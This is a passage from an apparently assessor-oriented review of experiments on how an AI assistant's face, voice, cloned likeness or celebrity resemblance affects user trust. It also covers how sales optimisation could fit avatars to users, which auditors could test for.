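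The experiments are stronger evidence. The article reports four experiments in which people listening to advertisements trusted speakers more when the speaker's timbre was similar to their own. The dissertation describes five laboratory studies, with both human and AI voices, in which people were also more likely to accept a recommendation from a voice similar to theirs. In an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun said that timbre still mattered after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch. This makes it less likely that people just preferred speakers of their own sex.

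Even when an experimenter chooses speakers at random, how similar a speaker sounds to a listener depends partly on the listener's own voice. People with ordinary voices will sound like most speakers, and they may trust more or less easily than people with unusual voices. Cloning avoids this problem because the experimenter can give any listener a similar or a dissimilar voice.

Hyun told Nautilus that none of the AI voices in her experiments sounded exactly like the participant, and that a closer copy might seem creepy. Something similar happens with faces in advertisements, which work best when they are about 57% like the viewer's, according to research that the Advertising Research Foundation describes. The evidence for voices is mixed. Higher audio quality made clones more effective in *Digital Lyrebirds*, but better audio doesn't necessarily help people recognise their own voice.

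### How much of a voice people recognise as their own

Companies that want to avoid the creepy effect could blend the user's voice with a stranger's. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a stranger's voice can be added before people stop recognizing their own. They recorded 21 people reading for about ten seconds and cloned their voices with Cartesia, a commercial speech service that represents each voice as an embedding of 192 numbers. They paired each participant with a stranger of the same gender and age group who also had an American accent, and mixed the two embeddings number by number. Participants heard blends with every whole percentage of the stranger's voice from 0 to 100, in random order among unaltered recordings, and rated how much each sounded like them on a scale from 1 to 7.

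The average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, when the stranger's share of the voice reached 35.2% (95% confidence interval 31.4% to 38.1%). A voice that is almost two thirds the user's own may therefore no longer sound like theirs. By comparison, people judging whether a morphed face looked more like them or someone else changed their answer close to an even blend.

The 35% figure depends heavily on the quality of the clone. Participants rated real recordings of themselves 6.74 but their own unblended clones only 4.36, just 0.36 points above the middle of the scale. These clones scored about 2.1 out of 5 on an automatic measure of sound quality. A more accurate clone would start nearer to 6.74 and could probably be blended with more of a stranger's voice before participants stopped recognizing it as their own.

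These people also knew they were judging whether a voice was their own. The students in the Düsseldorf face experiment rarely noticed a resemblance when nobody had mentioned it, and someone asking an assistant about a phone bill has even less reason to listen for one. People also hear their own speech partly through the skull, which recordings don't capture, so even a perfect clone sounds slightly unfamiliar. Many participants in the trust game may not have recognised the rough clones they heard, and the effect may not have required recognition.

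Older participants accepted more of the stranger's voice before they stopped recognising their own, by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age. This result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the analysis covered only 17 of the participants. It is a reason to include older users in tests, but it doesn't establish that they are more vulnerable.

Software can't yet replace human listeners in these tests. In a study of 17 people, distances between voice embeddings did not predict when individuals stopped recognising their own voices, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Participants were also uncomfortable with having their voices manipulated, so users might react differently if a company openly offers an assistant in their own voice than if it hides whose voice it is using.

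### Professors, celebrities and content creators

When an assistant looks or sounds like someone the user knows, the user is usually meant to notice the resemblance. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual-reality experiment by Fu-Chia Yang, Siqi Guo and Christos Mousas. Participants talked to two AI agents about game development. One looked and sounded like Robert Howard, a game development professor they knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Both agents had the same knowledge, but participants rated the familiar one as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.

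Howard teaches the subject that the agents discussed. Students may have assumed that his double had learned from him or that he had approved its answers, either of which would be a sensible reason to trust it if true. They might not have trusted it more than the generic agent on an unrelated subject, such as mortgages. The two agents also differed in more than familiarity, since a character based on a distinctive person may be more engaging than a generic one.

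Celebrities can have a similar effect on people who have never met them. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two customer service experiments with digital twins, which are avatars that copy a specific person's identity. People found an avatar more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it resembled a celebrity, and they engaged with it more, whether an AI or a human controlled it.

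The likeness also softened people's reactions to the avatar's mistakes. This may be the most worrying finding about familiar people for someone assessing an assistant, because users normally learn from errors when to stop relying on a source, and a face that makes errors seem more forgivable would slow that learning. However, Yuan and colleagues studied perceptions and willingness to use the service, so their experiments don't show whether people accept more wrong answers from a celebrity avatar. Celebrities also tend to be attractive, which could account for some of the effect even among people who have never heard of them.

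Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, found much less. They distinguish three possible effects of a familiar voice: it could remind listeners of its owner, lead them to credit a new character with some of the owner's traits, or make the character seem like the same person. They tested the second and third in two German-language studies.

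In the first, 17 students rated their lecturer from memory. They then watched a virtual character speak for about 14 seconds with a clone of the lecturer's voice and with a clone of a stranger's. The second study used the voices of two social media creators, clips of about 43 seconds and 65 people who knew one of the creators well. The character's appearance and words stayed the same within each study. For each trait, the researchers calculated

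distance = |rating of the real person − rating of the character|

and expected it to be smaller when the character had the familiar voice.

With the lecturer's voice, the distance fell from 2.56 to 1.96 for likeability and from 1.74 to 1.28 for agreeableness. Neither result recurred in the second study, where only the distance for extraversion changed significantly, from 1.19 to 1.02 (p = 0.041). That study tested eight outcomes without correcting for their number. If the outcomes were independent and the voice had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three. The familiar voice did not significantly change the distance for trust.

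### Why the familiar-person studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose a listener rates a creator's trustworthiness at 4, the character with a stranger's voice at 3.5, and the same character with the creator's voice at 4.5. The familiar voice has raised trust by a full point, but both ratings of the character are 0.5 away from the creator's. The trust result in the study by Kuch and colleagues therefore shows only that ratings of the character did not move reliably closer to ratings of the creator. Determining whether the voice changed trust would require the average ratings for each voice.

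The studies also copied different kinds of people, so different traits could transfer to the character. If people distrust a creator whose videos they watch for fun, a successful transfer would make them trust the character less. The Purdue students met a professor's double in the professor's own field, where a good reputation was likely to help.

The quality of the clones probably also mattered. Listeners who know a voice can compare a clone with their detailed memory of it, and they notice small errors in accent and timing. Participants in the second study often recognised the creator but pointed out where the clone went wrong. They made one comment describing the familiar voice as natural or pleasant, compared with five for the unknown voice. Shimizu and colleagues cite a similar finding that people who know a speaker prefer real recordings, while strangers often prefer the polished sound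 of a clone.

Kuch and colleagues put more weight on the mismatch between voice and body as an explanation for the weak results. Their character had someone else's face, and its stiff movements drew more comments than almost anything else. The avatar at Purdue had both the professor's appearance and his voice, while participants in the trust game heard only a voice. But only three people complained that the familiar voice didn't fit the character, compared with one for the unknown voice, which is too few to show that the mismatch was the cause. Kuch and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people liked a robot more when its voice resembled their own, even though a robot's body doesn't match any person's voice.

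The samples may have been too small to detect some effects. With 65 people who each judge both voices, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 17 people, the difference would have to be about twice as large. Many effects of faces and voices on trust are smaller than that. Participants also had little to judge from a single clip of less than a minute, as several of them said.

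A clone of a listener's own voice may affect trust differently from a clone of a friend's or a celebrity's. People know how a friend should sound, so they can compare a poor imitation with the real voice. They are less familiar with how their own voice sounds to others, so a clone that resembles it can draw less scrutiny. This would explain why rough phone clones gained trust in the game while clones of creators had no clear effect, but no experiment has compared own-voice and friend-voice clones of equal quality. *When Intelligent Agents Sound Like My Friend* (Zhu and Choi, 2025) announced a laboratory experiment on how such voices affect perceptions and behaviour, but no results are available so far.

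None of these studies involved a voice that listeners took for the real person. Nautilus reports that a Californian, Deborah Del Mastro, wired $5,400 to a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter and played a recording of the daughter's panicked voice. Del Mastro believed she was hearing her daughter, whereas someone whose assistant openly uses a daughter's voice knows the daughter isn't speaking. Losses from such scams are therefore a poor guide to how much the voice would increase trust in the assistant's advice.

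### Comparisons that isolate the likeness

To test clones of participants' own voices, testers can pair participants by sex, age and accent, as they would for morphed faces. Each participant hears a clone of their own voice and a clone of their partner's, both made from the same kind of recording with the same software. This removes the main weakness of the trust game with clones, in which the comparison voice often didn't match the participant's sex.

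Such a test needs more people than most published tests had. If 79% of people trust an ordinary voice and 86% trust their own, a tester needs about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would need fewer people if each person made several decisions with each voice. A blend with about 60% of the user's voice would also be worth testing, because a company trying to avoid detection would be more likely to use a blend than a full clone.

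Testing the avatar of a familiar person also requires participants who have never seen or heard that person. Suppose students who know a professor rate his avatar 5.4 for trustworthiness and a generic one 4.6, while strangers rate them 5.0 and 4.7. The professor's avatar scores 0.8 points higher than the generic one among students and 0.3 points higher among strangers. Familiarity accounts for 0.5 points of the students' preference, and the other 0.3 reflects a face and voice that people would prefer without knowing him. The same subtraction works for the share of recommendations that people accept.

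Testers can check whether a mismatch between voice and body affects trust by pairing a familiar and an unfamiliar face with each of the two voices, which gives four versions of the avatar. If mismatch is the problem, the familiar voice should increase trust when paired with the familiar face and do little or nothing with the unfamiliar one. Half of the questions should fall outside the person's expertise. A student may have a reason to follow the advice of a game-development professor's avatar on game engines, but if the student follows its advice on loans just as readily, they are responding to the likeness.

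Participants should say how much they trust the real person before they meet the avatar, preferably some days earlier so that they don't guess the purpose of the test. The tester can then check whether the likeness of a trusted person increases reliance on the avatar while the likeness of a distrusted person reduces it. The average effect across both groups could be near zero even if the likeness strongly affected each group.

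## Judging which effects survive a live conversation

Most of the studies so far asked people to judge a photograph, a short recording or a single message. Someone who talks to an assistant for five minutes has much more evidence, because the assistant answers questions, pauses, misunderstands and is sometimes plainly wrong. This evidence could outweigh a first impression, as a partner's record did in the trust games. But a first impression could also affect how users interpret what they hear, so that they excuse an attractive assistant's mistakes. Few experiments have tested appearance during an actual exchange, and most of those measured ratings rather than reliance.

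### Attractiveness against reliability

Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski (2017), in *Brains or Beauty*, varied an agent's looks and reliability in the same experiment. They gave 19 people multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, with 40 seconds for each question and a search engine on a second screen. Participants gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer or for running out of time, and could win a $25 gift card by doing well. On six of the 15 questions in each set, an agent appeared and offered to tell them the answer.

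Each participant completed four sets, one for each combination of looks and reliability. The reliable agents made five correct suggestions out of six, and the less reliable ones made three. The attractive agents had faces built from the features that 100 British raters found beautiful, and voices with some rise and fall. The neutral agents had plainer faces and flat voices. Participants, who were all heterosexual, saw only agents of the opposite sex. On average, they rated the attractive faces 4.8 out of 7 and the neutral ones 3.9.

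Participants said they trusted the attractive agents more, while reliability had no detectable effect on their ratings. They even thought the less reliable attractive agent was more accurate than the reliable neutral one. Yuksel and colleagues concluded that attractiveness matters at least as much as reliability.

The design made reliability hard to notice, though. Participants saw an agent's face every time it appeared, but they could learn its reliability only from six suggestions, and reliable agents gave just two more right answers than unreliable ones. Each participant also saw the same attractive face in a reliable set and in an unreliable one. The researchers told them to treat each agent as new, but anyone who remembered the face could have confused the two agents' records.

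The agents' looks had no detectable effect on overreliance, measured by how many wrong suggestions people accepted (p = 0.87). The experiment could easily have missed an effect, because each participant received only four wrong suggestions from attractive agents and four from neutral ones. Some evidence suggested that attractiveness helped people take good advice. They accepted more correct suggestions from the reliable attractive agent than from the less reliable agents, while the reliable neutral agent had no significant advantage. That pattern only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers tested many outcomes, so it could be due to chance.

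The agents now look dated. They were still, two-dimensional faces with text-to-speech voices, and participants couldn't ask them questions or hear their reasons. The neutral voices also sounded more like machines, so the "attractive" agents sounded more human as well as looking better. Today's avatars move and respond, which gives users more reasons to like them and more chances to notice something wrong.

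Four more people later did the task with the voices alone. Attractiveness had no significant effect, and the participants said they had been too absorbed in the questions to notice much difference between the voices. Four people are too few to be conclusive, but their comments suggest that effects found when listeners only rate a voice may shrink when they need an answer from it.

### Adding a face to a voice

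The most direct way to find out what a face contributes is to compare an avatar with the same assistant using voice alone. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*. Ten psychology practitioners each played a distressed first-year student in four conversations of five to seven minutes, two with a virtual human and two with only a voice. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the agent from 0 to 10.

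Trust averaged 7.05 (SD 1.50) with the virtual human and 7.5 (SD 1.76) with voice alone. The researchers did not test the difference for significance. Each average comes from 20 ratings, so a single participant who rated both virtual humans 4.5 points lower than both voices could produce the whole gap of 0.45. If the difference between each participant's ratings of the two formats had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, so the true difference could favour either format.

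The two formats also ran on different platforms. The virtual human came from the company Soul Machines, and the voice was ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, so participants may have been judging differences in voice or response time as well as the face.

The interviews are more useful than the averages because they show why a face might have opposite effects on different people. One participant liked having a friendly face to talk to. Another found the agent's negative expressions distressing, and a third said that with voice alone they could imagine someone they trusted. Wen and colleagues suggest that older users are less comfortable with virtual humans, but only three of the ten participants were over 35.

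### Speaking avatars and shopping choices

A much larger experiment compared speaking avatars with a text chatbot and measured choices as well as ratings. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke about packaging and the environment for at least five minutes, each with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. The fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All five AI agents had the same facts.

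Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories, such as shampoo and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging, and the score was the number of times participants chose the one with less, from 0 to 4. They did not pay for anything or receive the products.

All four avatars led people to choose more of the less-packaged products than the text chatbot did. The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman, because neither had a famous identity or a special persuasive strategy. The woman raised the score by 0.40 more than the chatbot did (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra choice in every ten. The celebrity and the activist did not do significantly better than the unnamed woman.

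The unnamed woman's advantage did not appear in the trustworthiness ratings, which averaged 4.62 out of 7 for her and 4.57 for the chatbot. An assessor who relied on ratings would have concluded that the avatar made no difference.

The experiment can't show whether her face contributed to the effect. The avatar groups saw a picture, heard a voice and spoke their replies, while the chatbot group read and typed. Because the pictures were static, the voice or the act of speaking is at least as plausible a cause as the face. The AI also composed its replies live, so the groups did not get identical wording. Participants may have chosen the products they thought the researchers wanted them to choose, especially after saying aloud that they cared about packaging.

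The effect did not extend to outcomes that required more of participants. None of the agents significantly increased the portion of a bonus that participants pledged to a climate cause or participants' willingness to share climate information.

Earlier comparisons of formats also give mixed results. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment in which a visible agent made people feel more strongly that someone was with them but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. In another experiment, text, voice and avatar versions of a simulated future self had similar effects. Any effect of a face probably depends on the decision, and it may be easiest to find in a small, free choice made straight after the conversation.

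### Realistic faces and cartoon faces

Muse's default avatar is a cartoon, so it matters whether people trust cartoons less than realistic faces. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag tested this with 491 people in Germany in early 2024. Each person watched one of four one-minute videos in which an avatar explained research on treating colour blindness. The avatar was realistic or cartoon-like, and male or female. All four videos used the same script, and the researchers did not label them as AI-generated.

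Participants in Baake and colleagues' study rated realistic avatars higher than cartoon ones on expertise, integrity and benevolence, by roughly 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations respectively. The researchers had expected the cartoons to seem more trustworthy, because many people find almost-human faces unsettling, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Male avatars scored higher than female ones on expertise, but not on integrity or benevolence.

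The researchers made only one video of each type, so the result may reflect those particular faces. The realistic pair may have been better looking or better animated. They also averaged only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.07 for the cartoons. Newer avatars could look almost human and cause the unease that these did not, or they could be convincing enough to avoid it. Many participants answered "don't know" to some questions about trustworthiness, which suggests they found it odd to judge the integrity of a character they had watched for a minute.

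These avatars also never had to answer questions. A realistic face may help in a prepared video but become a disadvantage in conversation, where people can discover that the agent is less capable than it looks.

### How realism can lead to disappointment

People expect a humanlike face to come with human abilities. Someone who talks to a photorealistic avatar may expect it to reply promptly, notice confusion and remember what they said a minute ago. They would expect less of a text box. If users expected a realistic avatar to be right 90% of the time and a cartoon 70% of the time, and both were right 80% of the time, the realistic avatar would disappoint them and the cartoon would pleasantly surprise them.

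*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) describes a 2003 experiment by Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca that provides some evidence for this. People had a stronger sense of being with someone when the other party had a less humanlike image. The proposed explanation was that the more humanlike images raised expectations that went unmet. But feeling that you are with someone is different from trusting them, and the images of 2003 were crude.

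Delay is one of the easiest failures to notice. In spoken English, the gap between speakers' turns averages about 239 milliseconds, and people may hear a longer silence as hesitation or confusion. According to Meta, Muse takes about 870 milliseconds to respond, and some avatars in recent experiments took several seconds. A face that stares silently for three seconds looks broken, though a user reading text would hardly notice the same wait.

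Developers can fill the delay by making a character appear to think. Arora and colleagues had 18 people talk to a virtual-reality character that took about two seconds to reply. While they waited, the character did nothing, said something like "hmm", tapped its fingers or looked around as if thinking, or had a loading symbol over its head. The thinking gestures made it seem more lifelike than the loading symbol did. But the symbol accurately showed that software was processing a request. A user could easily mistake the gestures for a sign of careful thought, although they were stock animations unrelated to how hard the question was.

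Realism might therefore raise trust at first and then make it fall faster after a mistake. It could also make users more forgiving, as they were when a celebrity's digital twin made errors. A tester could check by having a realistic avatar and a cartoon make the same obvious error halfway through a conversation, then comparing how often users follow each one's advice before and after it.

### Identical rejections from different interviewers

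In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), a live, photorealistic avatar interviewed 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States for an imaginary customer-support job. In about three minutes, it asked four questions, responded to the answers and sometimes asked a follow-up. Everyone then watched their interviewer deliver the same rejection, whatever they had said.

The avatar was Black or white and male or female. The researchers assigned it so that it shared the participant's race, gender, both or neither. If people trust those who resemble them, participants should have trusted matching avatars more.

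Matching had no detectable effect on trust. Average ratings in the four groups ranged from 5.44 to 5.53 out of 7. With just over 100 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error for the effect of a shared race is about 0.3 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. A face of the same race also resembles someone much less closely than a morph made from their own photograph.

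Participants rated their trust before they heard about the rejection, so the experiment can't show whether bad news reduces trust more for some avatars than for others. They answered questions about bias and fairness after the rejection, and the avatar's identity seemed to affect those answers. On average, both groups disagreed that their ethnicity had affected their treatment, but people who had faced an avatar of another race disagreed less, with an average of 2.19 out of 5, compared with 1.82 for the others.

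The fairness ratings are harder to explain. People thought the outcome was about equally fair when the avatar shared both their race and gender (2.92 out of 5) and when it shared neither (2.90), but less fair when it shared only one (2.62 for race and 2.64 for gender). Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed signals invite closer scrutiny. Their starting theory was that people favour members of their own group, which predicts the lowest ratings when the avatar shared neither trait. The result was only moderately significant (p = 0.03) and was one of many they tested, so it needs to be replicated before it is used to design an interviewer.

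Participants also trusted the Black avatars' competence slightly more than the white avatars' (5.64 versus 5.28). The study used only two avatars of each race, and two individual faces can easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to race. *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with 218 people, found that a virtual interviewer's gender and skin colour did not significantly affect the overall interview experience.

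For someone assessing a product, when people are asked to rate their trust matters as much as the ratings they give. A rating taken while the conversation is going well can miss reactions that appear only after the assistant says something unwelcome.

### How long an effect lasts

An assistant's users may see the same avatar for months. Half of the participants in the environmental experiment (287 people) chose products again about two months after the first conversation. The table gives each group's advantage, in products out of four, over the people who had no conversation, with 95% confidence intervals.

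| Agent | Straight after the first conversation | About two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | 0.66 (0.22 to 1.10) |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | 0.45 (−0.02 to 0.92) |
| Emma Watson | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.29 (−0.18 to 0.76) |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | 0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76) |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.50 to 0.40) |

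Only the whale still had a significant advantage. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn think it may have been a memorable reminder. After the first conversation, 22 of the 97 people who had talked to the whale mentioned affected animals, their ecosystems or the animal's point of view in their feedback, compared with one person across all the other groups. But the whale did not do significantly better than the other avatars as a group (p = 0.056), so it may not be more effective than they are.

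The later figures don't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts, because participants could talk to their agent again in between. They also don't establish that the ordinary avatar's effect wore off, because the interval for the unnamed woman includes both zero and her initial effect of 0.40.

Surveys can follow people in their normal lives for longer, but the researchers don't choose which assistant each person uses. *Tool or Social Actor?* (Stefanie Klein and Utz, 2026) ran four survey waves among people who already used conversational AI, with 618 respondents in the first and 485 in the last. It asked whether they saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor, whether they mainly typed or spoke to it, and how credible they found it.

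Within a single wave, seeing the AI as a tool or as a social actor was linked to its credibility through how much people enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed. Whether they mainly typed or spoke had no such link. This correlation could arise because some people are enthusiastic about AI in general and rate it highly on everything.

To deal with that problem, Klein and Utz used a model that separates stable differences between people from changes within each person:

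rating = average for that wave + the person's usual difference from the average + the person's deviation in that wave

Someone whose enjoyment is usually 5 out of 7 and who reports 6 in one wave has a deviation of about +1, if the average hasn't changed. The model then tests whether deviations in one wave predict deviations in the next:

next credibility deviation = a · credibility deviation now + b · enjoyment deviation now

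If enjoyment makes an assistant seem more credible later, b should be positive. The model did not support the idea that changes in how people saw the AI changed its credibility through enjoyment, perceived intelligence or a sense of company. The links within each survey wave may therefore mostly reflect differences between respondents. The model could also fail to detect an effect that arises during a conversation and fades before the next survey.

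The survey covered text and voice, not faces, and measured credibility through ratings, so it isn't direct evidence of whether an avatar makes people follow bad advice for months. It is still a reason to distrust a company's finding that customers who enjoy its avatar also believe it more.

### Appearance beside style and argument

An assistant can also gain trust through its wording rather than its appearance. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chattier AI makes people more willing to believe false information. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that 477 people believed they were testing a health assistant. Each sent it one prompt and received a wrong answer, and the answers varied in how conversational they were.

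People who got the more conversational answer found the information more credible, even when it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. A small warning icon was not enough to reduce their trust. Some participants could also click a button to verify the information, and nearly half of them did. Trust fell only among those who clicked. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button may explain only part of the drop.

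This experiment comes closer to measuring overreliance than most studies of faces do, because the information was false. But participants only had to rate its credibility, not act on it. The experiment also didn't vary a face or voice, so it can't show whether style matters more than appearance.

The environmental experiment allows a rough comparison between the effects of format and content. The four avatars said very different things. The whale described the damage to its home, and the Thunberg likeness challenged people to live up to their values. These differences had no significant effect on immediate product choices, but switching from a text chatbot to an ordinary speaking avatar did. On environmental attitudes, measured from 1 to 7, the ordinary avatar had no significant advantage over the chatbot, but the whale raised attitudes by 0.31 points more than the ordinary avatar did. The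 format may have been enough to influence a quick choice, while changing people's views took a particular character and story.

Arguments can also change minds without any face or voice. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories through typed conversations with an AI. If users rely heavily on a speaking avatar, an assessor should check whether they rely just as much on its text version before attributing this to the avatar's face or voice.

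A direct comparison would need two scripts with the same facts and errors, one conversational and one plain. A tester could present each script as text, as a voice and as a voice with a moving face. Comparing the two scripts in the same format would show the effect of style. Comparing the three versions of each script would separate the effect of the voice from that of the face.

### Strength of the evidence for each cue

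| Cue | Setting | Outcome measured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive face and voice | Quiz with suggestions from still faces, by Yuksel and colleagues | Ratings of trust and accuracy; suggestions accepted | Weak for ratings (19 people); no sign of overreliance, but a very insensitive test |
| Virtual human or voice alone | Role-played peer support, by Wen and colleagues | Trust rating | Very weak (ten people, different platforms, no significance test) |
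| Speaking avatar or text chatbot | Live conversation about packaging, by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | Unpaid product choices | Moderate for an immediate effect of the whole format; none for the face alone; weak after two months |
| Realistic or cartoon face | One-minute video, by Baake and colleagues | Ratings of expertise, integrity and benevolence | Moderate for these videos; weak for avatars in general and for conversation |
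| Shared race or gender | Live job interview, by Lau and colleagues | Trust rating before rejection; ratings of bias and fairness after it | Moderate evidence against a large effect on trust; weak for bias and fairness |
| Typing or speaking | Everyday use over four survey waves, by Klein and Utz | Credibility rating | Weak for cause and effect, because people chose how to use the AI |
| Conversational wording, for comparison | One exchange with a health chatbot, by Liao and Sundar | Credibility of false information | Moderate for ratings; untested for decisions |

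## Finding out whether a product fits its avatar to each user

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the faces and voices and knew why they had chosen them, but someone assessing a finished product sees only the result. If one avatar looks like its user, that may be a coincidence, because any face resembles some people. The assessor has to compare the avatars that different people get, and check whether each person's avatar changes when they supply a different photograph or recording.

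### Four ways to exploit appearance

| Method | Data it needs | Incentive | Trace it leaves | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted-looking default for everyone | Ratings or sales figures for some candidate faces | Cheap, and works without personal data | Every account gets the same face | Shared defaults are normal; choosing one because people trust it is possible, but not documented |
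| Repeated comparison of faces and voices | A log of who saw which version and what they did next | Finds whatever keeps users or sells most | Accounts get different versions, which change over time | Documented for advertisements and product pictures, not for assistants |
| A face or voice derived from the user's own | The user's photograph or recording | May gain trust without the user noticing | The avatar changes when the photograph or recording does | Documented for media that users request and for some advertisements; hidden use by an assistant is only possible |
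| The likeness of someone the user knows | Photographs or recordings of that person, and knowledge of whom the user trusts | Borrows trust that someone else has earned | The avatar changes with the user's contacts, and the copied person may find out | Documented for shared images and videos; for assistants, mainly in experiments |

HeyGen's *How to Get Started with LiveAvatar* suggests using live avatars for customer support and "personalized sales." A business that deploys one usually gives all its customers the same face, so comparing accounts can't reveal why the company chose it. The assessor has to rate the face against plausible alternatives or ask the company.

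Online shops already compare pictures repeatedly. *Dynamic Product Image Generation and Recommendation at Scale for Personalized E-commerce* (2024) describes live tests in which generated backgrounds increased clicks by about 15% over the original product pictures. In another test, an algorithm used data about each user to choose the prompt for the picture.

*Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) reports that AI-generated fashion items got 15.58% more clicks than human-designed items from the same shops and had a 17.27% higher conversion rate. The researchers attribute this partly to the AI-generated human models in the pictures. The clothes also differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the models, but they give shops a good reason to keep testing faces.

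*Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) generates a separate advertisement for each user from that user's past clicks. Xu, Feng and colleagues argue that ordinary click rates capture only average preferences. Their data cover 1,145,371 users of the Chinese shopping site JD.com, with an average of more than 16 clicked advertisements each. The system adapts the wording and the background behind a product, not a face, but a company could collect reactions to avatars in the same way.

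Snapchat is the closest documented case of a company using people's own faces to sell to them. Its My Selfie tool makes AI images of users from their selfies. 404 Media's *Snapchat Reserves the Right to Use AI-Generated Images of Your Face* reported that the terms let Snapchat use those images in advertisements and that the setting permitting this was on by default. According to PetaPixel's *Snapchat Can Use Images of Your Face in Ads* (2024), the terms said these advertisements would be "visible only to you", and 404 Media found one example through a Reddit post. Researchers can't look for such advertisements from outside, so they depend on users to report them.

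A company could reuse voice recordings in a similar way. Hyun, who studies how similar voices persuade people, told Nautilus that companies probably use some voice data to serve customers better, but that "we don't really know what they're doing with our voices".

Meta and Google both let people share their likenesses with others. In the Meta AI and Vibes apps, users can let approved followers, mutual followers or everyone add them to images and videos, according to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*. Meta notifies people when another user adds them. An assistant that presented advice with a friend's face would also need to know which friend the user trusts, and a social network could estimate this from messages.

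### How a sales target can produce resemblance

Nobody has to decide to build lookalike avatars. Suppose a product represents each user's photograph as an embedding x and each available avatar face as an embedding z. It predicts how likely a user is to buy something from an avatar with this score:

score = w₁x₁z₁ + w₂x₂z₂ + … + wₙxₙzₙ

The software learns the weights from past sales. If people buy slightly more from faces like their own, sales will be higher when x₁ and z₁ have the same sign, and likewise for the other pairs, so the weights will be positive. For example, if each embedding has two numbers and both weights are 0.1, a user at (1, −1) gets a score of 0.2 with a face at (1, −1) and −0.2 with a face at (−1, 1). The software picks the face with the higher score, which is the one that resembles the user, even though its engineers designed it only to increase sales.

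This can happen only if resemblance increases sales. The Düsseldorf experiment found no effect of resemblance on investment, but it could have missed a small one, and a product with many users can be tuned using very small effects. If 2.0% of users buy from an avatar with an unrelated face and 2.1% buy from a lookalike, a test needs about 315,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for a laboratory, but a company whose app has tens of millions of users could run the test.

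Even without photographs, the software could learn from users' age, sex and location that some groups respond better to certain faces. It could also learn each user's taste from their reactions to earlier avatars, and some users may prefer features like their own.

Advertising provides real evidence that optimisation can match people with similar faces. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, ran Facebook advertisements that were identical except for the person pictured. They told Facebook to aim for visits to a website. Facebook then ranked competing advertisements for each user by

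advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advertisement quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. With stock photographs, advertisements showing Black people went to an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for those showing white people. With synthetic faces of adults, the figures were 81% and 50%. Advertisements showing older faces also tended to reach older users.

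Facebook chose viewers for a picture, while an assistant would choose a picture for a viewer, but both choices depend on the same kind of prediction. The pictures matched viewers in race and age, so the experiment doesn't show that optimisation finds individual lookalikes. Optimisation doesn't always lead to resemblance, either. Facebook showed pictures of younger women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over, so an assistant with the same goal might give an older man a young woman's face.

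*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an earlier study of Facebook, found that the choice of picture skewed the audience before users had reacted to the advertisement. A company might likewise fit an avatar to a new user in the first session, if it had learned from other users' reactions to similar faces. Auditors therefore shouldn't assume that new accounts will show no sign of fitting.

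Optimisation can also turn a small preference into a large difference in what people see. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) compared four pictures in an advertisement with Meta's budget tool on and off. With the tool off, each picture got a quarter of the money. The uncropped picture of a light-skinned model got 12.8 likes per dollar, and the uncropped picture of a dark-skinned model got 10.5. With the tool on, the first got 66% of the money and the second got 14.8%. This was one small campaign, costing about $42 for each setting, but in it a 22% advantage in likes per dollar accompanied a more than fourfold difference in spending.

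### Reading the terms and listing the data

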